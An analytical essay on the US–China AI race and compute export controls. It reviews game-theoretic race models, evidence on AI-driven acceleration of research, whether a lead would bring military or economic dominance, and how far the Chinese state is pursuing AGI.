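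Making a technology safer can also backfire. In one numerical example with low enmity and one state ahead, both states always deployed their most powerful version if each attempt had less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The state that was behind held back if the chance was slightly higher. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from just above this threshold to just below it therefore made the race as a whole more dangerous. Larger improvements still reduce the danger, and so do small ones when enmity is high enough that states would deploy anyway.

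Stafford and colleagues advise against concluding that outsiders should manipulate the gap. In their model, either widening or narrowing the gap can increase the danger, while reducing enmity never does. Another paper, *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, considers a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader that withholds everything cannot offer this bargain. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap.

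### Pauses, fragmentation and compute

Papers from late 2026 study whether a leader would slow down voluntarily. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" using a model of two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate as safety research advances. The further a firm's AI gets above the threshold, the greater the danger. In one equilibrium, the trailing firm always races. The leader races until its AI is a certain distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

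Denying compute to the follower would give safety research more time to catch up before the follower does, as supporters of denial hope. The longer lead makes a pause possible, but the leader might still not pause. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pausing, yet there can be an equilibrium in which both firms race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

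The lead over a foreign rival may matter less when more than two firms compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Export controls do not reduce the number of American competitors. The same paper cites a 2023 model by Jensen and colleagues of how compute prices and safety subsidies affect developers. That model is closer to the subject of chips, but it deals with the price of compute rather than who may buy it.

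*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long states would keep to an agreement to restrain AI while the stock of compute grows and a follower catches up. It assumes how compute grows, which simplifies the mathematics but means that a restriction in the model cannot lead a country to build more chip factories. That possibility is an important part of the dispute over denial. The paper notes that investment could change how quickly a follower catches up, and that its numbers are illustrative rather than causal estimates.

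### Which payoff has to change

Many arguments about the race use a simpler kind of game, in which two countries each choose to race or hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ascribe to supporters of racing, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result by assuming that country $i$ wants to maximise

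$$U_i = m_i - \psi\, m_j,$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are its own and its rival's AI capability and $\psi$ measures rivalry. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so each country reduces it to the minimum. This follows almost immediately from the formula, which contains no cost for a disaster. Even with $\psi$ at zero, a country would lose by slowing down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because they argue that racing raises the risk of losing control of AI, of its misuse and of nuclear war. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain lasting dominance. The table shows one country's payoffs at each step, followed by an invented version in which racing alone is worth even less.

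| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| More dangerous race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Smaller prize as well | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race if the rival races; otherwise either |
| Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Do what the rival does |

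In the third version, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from this version that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it has only stopped being strictly dominant. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still choose to race, even if the race became more dangerous, as long as racing together remained better than holding back alone.

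Restraint is the best reply to restraint only when mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone, as in the last row. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Restraint would be the best reply to a rival that races only if a race between both countries were worse than letting the rival race alone. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in human extinction might accept that ranking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they set this aside in their payoffs.

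They also argue that a country's choice influences its rival's, which the table cannot represent. Suppose China would hold back with a probability of 60 per cent if America did, but only 20 per cent if America raced. Using the third version's numbers, restraint is worth 1.8 to America and racing 1.4. The exact figures mean little, but the example shows that their case rests more on this influence than on the revised table.

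Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the contest over superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and race only if they expect the other to. Katzke and Futerman assume, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. On those assumptions, a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy at home. The contest is a trust dilemma only if these dangers are bad enough that a country would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. War is the most plausible reason for that preference, because a rival that expects permanent defeat has a motive to attack before the race is over. Roussel, Lauwaert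 and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Denial can change these payoffs too, which gives its supporters a good argument. If China has too few chips to win quickly, America loses less by holding back alone. Suppose that in the third version, America's payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to 1.5. Restraint is then never worse for America than racing, and it is better if China races. Denial would let America hold back without having to trust Beijing. But denial also changes China's payoffs. If China loses access to chips whether or not it shows restraint, it has less to gain from holding back.

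An agreement between the two would face a similar problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and lists what determines whether breaking it pays. If losing the race is worth nothing, a country gains by breaking the agreement when

$$(1 - d) \times p \times W > 1.$$

Here $d$ is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, $p$ is the chance that the first country to cheat goes on to win, and $W$ is the value of winning. Suppose winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement. If the other side detects cheating quickly, $p$ may be close to 0.5, and any chance of catastrophe makes cheating worse than keeping the agreement. If a head start raises $p$ to 0.9, cheating is the better choice unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 44 per cent. A large compute gap would lower $p$ for China and raise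 it for the United States. China would then have less incentive to cheat but more reason to fear American cheating.

### The stag hunt

A *stag hunt* is a trust dilemma illustrated with two hunters. Together they can catch a stag, which is the best outcome for both. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt hares.

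In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin argues that a stag hunt describes the present rivalry better than a prisoner's dilemma. Graylin is an honorary senior fellow at the Center for China Analysis and has spent 35 years in the technology business. In his version, the stag is superintelligence and the permanent dominance it promises, and the hares are useful AI applications in factories, hospitals and other countries' systems. He thinks the United States is hunting the stag alone while China catches hares, which leaves the United States with the worst payoff in the game.

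The American pursuit of dominance doesn't fit the stag hunt. Hunters catch a stag together and share it, but two countries cannot share dominance over each other. If China joined the pursuit, the result would be the arms race that Graylin wants to avoid, whereas hunting the stag together gives both players their best outcome. The lone hunter in the game also fails because its partner is missing, while Graylin expects the United States to fail because AI has no finish line and competitors will soon copy any advance. Both are reasons to think that dominance is unattainable, with or without China's help.

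The stag hunt does fit if the stag stands for safe development under mutual restraint and the hare for racing alone. A country that holds back while its rival races then gets the worst payoff, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Graylin comes closer to this version when he recommends that both countries concentrate on practical uses of AI first and pursue superintelligence together once they know how to manage its risks. He also acknowledges that the real situation may combine a stag hunt in commerce with a prisoner's dilemma in national security.

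Graylin's other objection to the prisoner's dilemma is that countries meet repeatedly and can see what each other does. He calls tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, the mathematically optimal strategy for such a game. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, although no single strategy is best against every opponent. But it works only if there will be a later round in which to punish cheating. A decisive strategic advantage would end the game, so a supporter of racing can accept Graylin's point about repetition and still expect the last round to be a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides choose different games because they disagree about what the winner would gain.

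### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single competitor, although several American companies compete with one another. *Racing to the Precipice* allows any number of teams but gives them all the same enmity. If enmities differ, the same reasoning implies that the leader's safety cannot exceed its lead over any competitor divided by that competitor's enmity. Suppose an American competitor is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese one is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. The American competitor caps the leader's safety at 0.5 and the Chinese one at 0.33, so China sets the limit even though it is further behind. If denial doubles the lead over China to 0.6, the leader's safety rises only to 0.5, and further denial does not raise it, because the American competitor now sets the limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* also omits this interaction between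 domestic and foreign competition, since it does not solve for the choices of governments and their domestic laboratories together.

The 2013 model also assumes that safety work only slows a team down. But some safety work improves the product, since customers want AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. If these improvements offset half the slowdown, a lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.5 would allow a safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Doubling the lead would raise safety by the same amount, but with a risk of provoking China that improving the product doesn't carry. The offset would not apply to precautions that customers never notice, such as delaying a model to test for rare but catastrophic failures.

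Finally, the basic model fixes each team's capability in advance, so a laggard cannot learn from the leader. In practice, researchers publish and change jobs, and competitors copy or steal. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Soviet spying brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A lead in chips would not stop competitors from copying the leader's methods, and they could do so while the leader spent its extra time on safety. Safety techniques can spread in the same way. A leader that published them could make the laggard's models less dangerous, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, this could also make a hesitant laggard confident enough to deploy.

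## Is there a lasting prize for arriving first?

In the formal models, the modeller picks the value of winning. Supporters of a race to AGI think the real value is enormous, because the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage and could dominate everyone else. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses a more practical standard, counting China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party loses power entirely or the country stops being a great power. The United States would not meet either standard just by being richer or better armed than China.

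The argument that AGI would bring such an advantage has four steps:

1. AI takes over much of the work of AI research. This requires systems that can choose good experiments as well as write code.
2. Progress compounds, as each generation of AI helps to build a better one. AI has to get better at finding improvements faster than the improvements get harder to find.
3. A lead of a few months grows into a large gap in capability. The leader has to enter the period of fast progress first, and its rival must be unable to copy the results quickly.
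4. The leader turns capability into military or economic dominance. It has to do so before the rival catches up.

AI could transform the world economy without compounding in this way, but arriving first would then matter much less.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

The mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress can fizzle out, even when machines do all the research, if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

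Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. In the version of their model that they fit to data, this happens when

$$r \times h \times q > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms become more efficient when developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Of the other two terms, $h$ is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and $q$ is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

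They set $r$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set $q$ at about 6.5, so $h$ has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index would therefore have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The actual figure seems to be lower. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's best models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain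 itself, but is getting stronger and might cross the threshold soon.

The engineers' estimate of their own productivity is probably too high. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, surveyed technical workers in 2026 and found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Engineers' time is also only one input to research, so research as a whole speeds up by less than the engineers do.

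The threshold is just as uncertain. The figure of three for algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first and largest stage of training. Estimates that cover all stages range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. If the figure is 10 and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent estimate. But the threshold would rise if research inputs were growing faster than threefold. They may be, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore cannot rule out that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun, though it makes this look unlikely.

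Two more of Anthropic's self-reported measures point towards faster research. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress because AI makes it easy to write more of them. The second measure is more relevant because it tests choosing what to try next, the skill that sceptics most often expect AI to lack. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

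Even an AI with excellent judgement has to wait for experiments to finish. About 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If better thinking cannot replace those experiments, a shortage of chips will slow progress however many AI researchers a company can run. That would make an intelligence explosion less likely but strengthen the case for compute denial, because a country with few chips would gain less from automating its research.

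Acceleration might also be confined to tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Some of these tasks leave little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts are likely, and that AI may get much better at AI research before it gets much better at messier work. Armies and governments depend on a lot of this messier work.

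### How a few months could become a large gap

The philosopher Toby Ord studies the most extreme possibilities. A common model of an intelligence explosion is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r,$$

where $A$ is an AI system's capability, $k$ is a constant and $r$ here measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If $r$ is 1, growth is exponential. If $r$ is even slightly above 1, capability becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, developers need time to design, train and test each new system. He calls the time for one round of improvement the *generation time*. If it cannot fall below some minimum, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot become infinite.

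Ord thinks a less dramatic course is plausible, in which AI shortens the time between generations of AI systems until it can't be shortened further, progress continues at a fast but steady rate, and capability eventually levels off. It might level off far below the limits of what intelligence can achieve, for example because some skills require data that nobody has.

A race could have a large prize even without an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Suppose two developers are three months apart, and each gets this tenfold speed-up when it reaches the same level of capability. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader has had the speed-up for three months, so it is 30 months of ordinary progress ahead. The follower is still three months behind in calendar time, and if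 both developers face the same ceiling, it catches up three months after the leader levels off. Until then, the leader has systems that its rival would normally have needed years to match.

Denial could increase this advantage by delaying the follower's speed-up and, if experiments need chips, by making it smaller. If the follower's research became only five times as fast, the lead would grow by five months of ordinary progress every month.

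Ord warns that measurements taken during such a period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how growth will continue. Slow growth now can later become very fast, and fast growth can slow down. A government would therefore have to decide on controls without knowing whether its lead was about to become much more valuable. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought rapid acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 8 per cent.

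### Can the leader keep its discoveries?

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson doubt that a lead in AI can last. In their May 2026 Lawfare essay, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge about it is "leaky".

Arbel and Tokson's best example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had suspected for years that using more compute at this stage would improve the answers, but nobody had shown that it worked on a large scale. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, yet DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that the most useful thing competitors learned from o1 was that the approach worked, which a company cannot hide while selling the product.

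Discoveries can also spread through publication and theft. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design that most language models now use, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies easier to spy on than nuclear weapons programmes because the companies' models are stored in networked commercial data centres. They conclude that faster American progress also speeds up China's.

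The example of o1 is strong evidence that a new method won't protect a lead for long at the current pace of research, but weaker evidence about a period of much faster research. If progress were ten times as fast, the four months between o1 and R1 would contain more than three years of progress at the current pace. Arbel and Tokson reply that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that hardware and electricity will limit self-improvement, so a competitor would catch up soon after starting its own cycle of self-improvement. This would shorten the leader's advantage, though it might still be large while it lasted.

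Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which they say depend on huge investments, industrial capacity and practical manufacturing knowledge that is hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers and researchers who change jobs. But AI depends on both kinds of knowledge. Although its methods leak, the best chips are made with those same lithography machines, which competitors have failed to copy. Leaked methods may also be less useful to a developer with little compute. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithmic progress in the first stage of training made models about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale.

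Supporters of denial can therefore accept that AI knowledge leaks and still expect a lead in chips to last. Arbel and Tokson think policymakers may be right to look for a sustainable lead in chip design, lithography, data centres and power. They object mainly to the idea that this lead is valuable enough for the United States to give up normal regulation to get it.

### Would greater capability mean military dominance?

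A sufficiently advanced AI might produce a "wonder weapon" that gets through an enemy's cyber defences and disables its command systems, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. It might also speed up science and industry so much that the balance of power shifts without a war. But China has nuclear weapons and could threaten to use them against a country that tried to subdue it. According to the literature that Rendall and colleagues review, AI might remove that threat by finding and destroying submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through.

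James Fearon, a political scientist, expects both to fail, according to the editors' summary of his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that an attacker could never test such a complicated operation under real conditions. A defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a country with a much larger economy and far stronger conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that exists whichever country arrives first.

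A supporter of the race could object that a superintelligence might find a method that no human has thought of. Nobody can rule this out, but a president who relied on such a method would be risking American cities on an untested plan, which would fail if even a few warheads survived. Fearon's argument is convincing for a lead of months, because the attacker would also have to build and deploy whatever the AI had designed. It is less certain for a lead of decades.

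Nuclear weapons also protect a country from only some kinds of defeat. The Soviet Union had thousands of them when it collapsed. By the IAPS standard, China would count as disempowered if economic decline ended its status as a great power, even with its nuclear forces intact.

Arbel and Tokson argue that the only way to win a military race for good is to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission. Graylin similarly thinks that a lead in superintelligence could vanish within weeks or months unless the leader was willing to launch an all-out attack. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen points out that getting the bomb first mattered a great deal during the Second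 World War, but it is less clear that coming second mattered as much in the Cold War. The value of a brief monopoly therefore depends on whether its holder is already fighting for survival.

### Would it mean economic dominance?

A company gains little lasting commercial advantage from having the best model if customers can easily switch to another. In 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month, according to Graylin. He adds that recent Chinese models come within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. Arbel and Tokson also see few of the network effects that helped social media companies keep their customers by making their products more useful as more people joined. This is good evidence about chatbots and coding assistants, but weaker evidence about an AI that could do most people's jobs, because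 its owner might profit more from using it than from selling access.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use, change the balance of power mainly through widespread adoption. In his account, the country that adopts them most widely gains more than the country that invents them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread new methods of machine production more widely and became the leading economy. Ding attributes such successes largely to institutions that train many ordinary engineers, and he finds that the gains take decades to arrive.

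So far, AI fits this pattern fairly well. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Armies can be slow too. Graylin writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for national security work, and he cites reports that it planned operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. A customer using models that old gains little from a developer's three-month lead.

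Ding's thesis may not apply to AGI, because the technologies he studied spread slowly while people learned new skills and reorganised their workplaces. An AI that could do those things itself might spread much faster. His thesis is also compatible with compute denial, because using AI throughout an economy takes chips too. If China's aim is wide adoption, a shortage of chips to run models could hurt it more than a few months' delay in training the best one.

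### A case that does not depend on AGI

Some supporters of denial can make their case without AGI. AI models can already find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, so the country with the better model has an advantage now. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model that could complete tasks that normally require a decade of experience. These results show that models have real cyber skills and are improving quickly, but they do not measure how much a country gains from having a better model than its adversary, or how well the models do against an alert defender.

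Graylin argues from recent events that any such advantage is brief. Claude Mythos Preview attracted attention in 2026 for its hacking ability, but he says new benchmarks show that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is available to the public, is equally good. He also cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos.

Even a brief lead can have lasting benefits in cybersecurity. If defenders get the better model three months before attackers do, they can use it to find and repair flaws, and the repairs will remain after the lead ends. But this works only if defenders are given early access and install the repairs promptly. Graylin's example also involves two American companies, and chip controls cannot stop one from catching up with the other. If OpenAI sells a model to everyone, or a thief copies Anthropic's, attackers can use it without training their own. The cyber argument therefore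 supports guarding the best models and releasing them to defenders first at least as strongly as it supports withholding chips.

### What a temporary prize would justify

The evidence supports some of these prizes much better than others, and each would require something different from denial.

| Possible prize | Best evidence for it | Main doubt | What denial would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
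| Permanent dominance | Theories of an intelligence explosion | Nuclear weapons, and rivals that follow within months | Keep China behind until the United States had made its advantage irreversible |
| A very large lead for months or a few years | Signs that AI is speeding up AI research | Limits on experiments, and slow adoption | Hold China back when progress speeds up |
| Faster economic growth | The history of general-purpose technologies | Wide adoption matters more than being first | Slow the use of AI across China's economy |
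| A head start in cyber defence | Tests of current models | Leaks, public releases and slow repairs | Delay attackers until defenders have fixed the flaws |

If the prize is permanent, denial could be worth almost any sacrifice short of war, even with a modest chance of success. If it is temporary, supporters have to weigh a limited benefit against lost sales, the risk of retaliation and the encouragement to Chinese chipmakers. They also have to say what the United States would do with the time it gained. Graylin, who opposes broad controls, accepts that in a conflict some controls could allow time to strengthen defences and coordinate with allies.

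Timing also matters more. A country that is three months behind loses little if research continues at its present pace, but it could lose a great deal if AI made research ten times as fast. Controls would then do most of their good in a short period whose timing nobody can predict, while their drawbacks build up every year. Starting early is still a reasonable precaution, because a large lead in chips takes time to build.

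If the prize is temporary, coming second is also less frightening, which is one of the best reasons China could have for staying calm about an American lead. American officials weaken that reason when they tell the world that the winner will dominate forever.

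## Is China pursuing the same goal?

The rival premise is partly a claim about what China wants. China's leading AI companies say they want to build AGI, but the Chinese government talks mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices. The government could change its priorities, so the premise also depends on how quickly China could switch to pursuing AGI.

### What the government has asked for

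China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its targets for AI in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The targets concern how widely AI is used. The "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The initiative, usually called AI+, covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. The State Council also wants research on new model designs and very large computing clusters, but as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), AI+ makes no direct reference to AGI.

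*China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, published in March 2026, mentions AGI in a single clause. The Chinese text calls for "exploring" development paths for general AI, at the end of a sentence that also encourages AI agents and robots. A full chapter then covers spreading AI through the economy and government. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes the wording as deliberately cautious, since "exploring" implies neither an early date nor confidence in any one method. The government's annual work report did not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), infers that officials think general AI is worth pursuing over several years but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

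Some foreign readers gave the clause much more weight. A post on the forum LessWrong was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, and one commenter warned against reaching that conclusion from a machine translation. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the State Council's 2017 AI plan had already listed mathematical models and theories of general AI as a research topic, so the clause is less of a turning point than it looks.

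Beijing's caution about AGI does not extend to AI in general. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another DigiChina contributor, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one, and found race-like language about winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), by contrast, calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions can be right, because the planners are most competitive about applications and want China to "seize the commanding heights" of AI's industrial uses. That goal is closer to the race for customers that some of Trump's advisers describe than to a race to AGI.

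### A term with two translations

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is a much lower standard. A chatbot that translates, writes code and answers legal questions is general-purpose even if a skilled human does all three better.

Chan argues that officials usually use the term in the weaker sense. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, used it in 2023, and the party newspaper *People's Daily* then explained it by contrasting it with AI that can do only one kind of task. Beijing's city government uses the term almost interchangeably with "AI".

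The newspaper's explanation does not fully fit this reading, however. It equates general AI with "strong AI" and says such a system can generalise as a human does, which is close to the English meaning of AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, used the same Chinese term for a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. The wording alone therefore does not establish what the planners meant. They attached no definition, deadline or budget to the clause, which is better evidence of their intentions.

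### What the developers want

Chinese executives are much less ambiguous. Chan quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's destination was "AGI", using the English acronym. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, says his company set out to discover what AGI ultimately is, not simply to make money. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he saw reaching AGI as a moonshot. In September 2025 Wu said AI would go beyond AGI to a superintelligence that could improve itself. American supporters of a race expect the same self-improvement to produce a decisive lead.

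Ambitious goals attract investors and researchers in China as they do in California, so these statements deserve some of the scepticism critics apply to American executives. Even so, they make it hard to argue that only Americans want AGI.

Chinese developers seem to be in less of a hurry. In 2025 a senior DeepSeek researcher warned that AI could take over human work in the next 10 to 20 years. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Transformer cites Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, who both think that AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world.

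China and the United States differ even more in spending than in rhetoric. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including the proceeds of its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centres. Transformer uses this comparison to show that Chinese investment is a fraction of the American level, but the comparison is rough because Zhipu is a start-up, whereas Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI out of their profits from shopping, games and advertising. A company like Zhipu cannot outspend OpenAI, but these figures do not measure how much China's largest companies could spend.

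Low spending is also ambiguous evidence of what developers want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, their restraint is partly a result of compute denial. The rival premise concerns what China would do without the controls, and spending by developers that cannot get the chips does not reveal that. The modest spending that critics cite as proof that there is no race may instead show that the controls are working.

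### Why Beijing might not be racing

Specialists who doubt that the Chinese state is racing to AGI give different reasons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He thinks AI+ looks much like what officials imagined for AI six years earlier. Graham Webster of Stanford University hears little in China of the "messianic" American story, in which one laboratory crosses a threshold and begins a new era for humanity. Ng adds that spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers. All three spoke to Transformer for an article that argues against the race story.

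Chan gives three explanations of his own. Many people in China doubt that current methods lead to AGI. Those who discuss AGI do not expect the winner to take everything. And policymakers treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, which nobody "won". Rebecca Arcesati qualifies this last point in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, published by the Berlin think tank MERICS. She writes that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

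Some of these reasons could disappear quickly. A convincing demonstration that AI can automate AI research would remove much of the doubt about current methods. A larger supply of chips would weaken Ng's argument against betting on scale. The confidence about coming second rests on experience. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical approach once someone has shown that it works. That confidence would fade if the lead of American models began to grow. The habits of thought that Sheehan and Webster describe would probably last longer.

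### The case that caution on paper proves little

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes the opposing view. It argues that Beijing is pursuing both AGI and wide adoption, because adoption brings growth and legitimacy while frontier research secures control of the technology. As evidence, it cites official projects such as Zhu's institute, which city and national authorities backed in 2020. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025. That month Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI.

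These projects are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state pay for research on AGI, under some definition of it, but weaker evidence that AGI is a top priority. Anhui's main event was a competition for more than 300 teams, with provincial subsidies that in some cases reached millions of dollars, which is very little compared with the cost of American data centres. The Jamestown Foundation also asserts that AI+ turned AGI into a set of national targets, but those targets are for the use of devices and agents. It treats a ministry's call for "general large models" as a step towards AGI, although the ministry was distinguishing such models from ones built for a single industry.

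A better argument is that Chinese plans are a poor guide to what China will do. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, writing for DigiChina, says that China tends to promise little in its clean energy plans and then deliver a lot. It added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021, the first year of the previous five-year plan, and 315 gigawatts in 2025. The government might therefore support AGI more by 2030 than the half-sentence on it in the March 2026 plan suggests.

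The government can also steer companies without giving them orders. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes how it already does this to promote Chinese-made chips. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products when government bodies compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved the power costs of some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts effectively require it. Sun stresses that the state does not tell companies which models to build. But it could use the same incentives to reward work on AGI, and companies that already want to build AGI would need little persuading.

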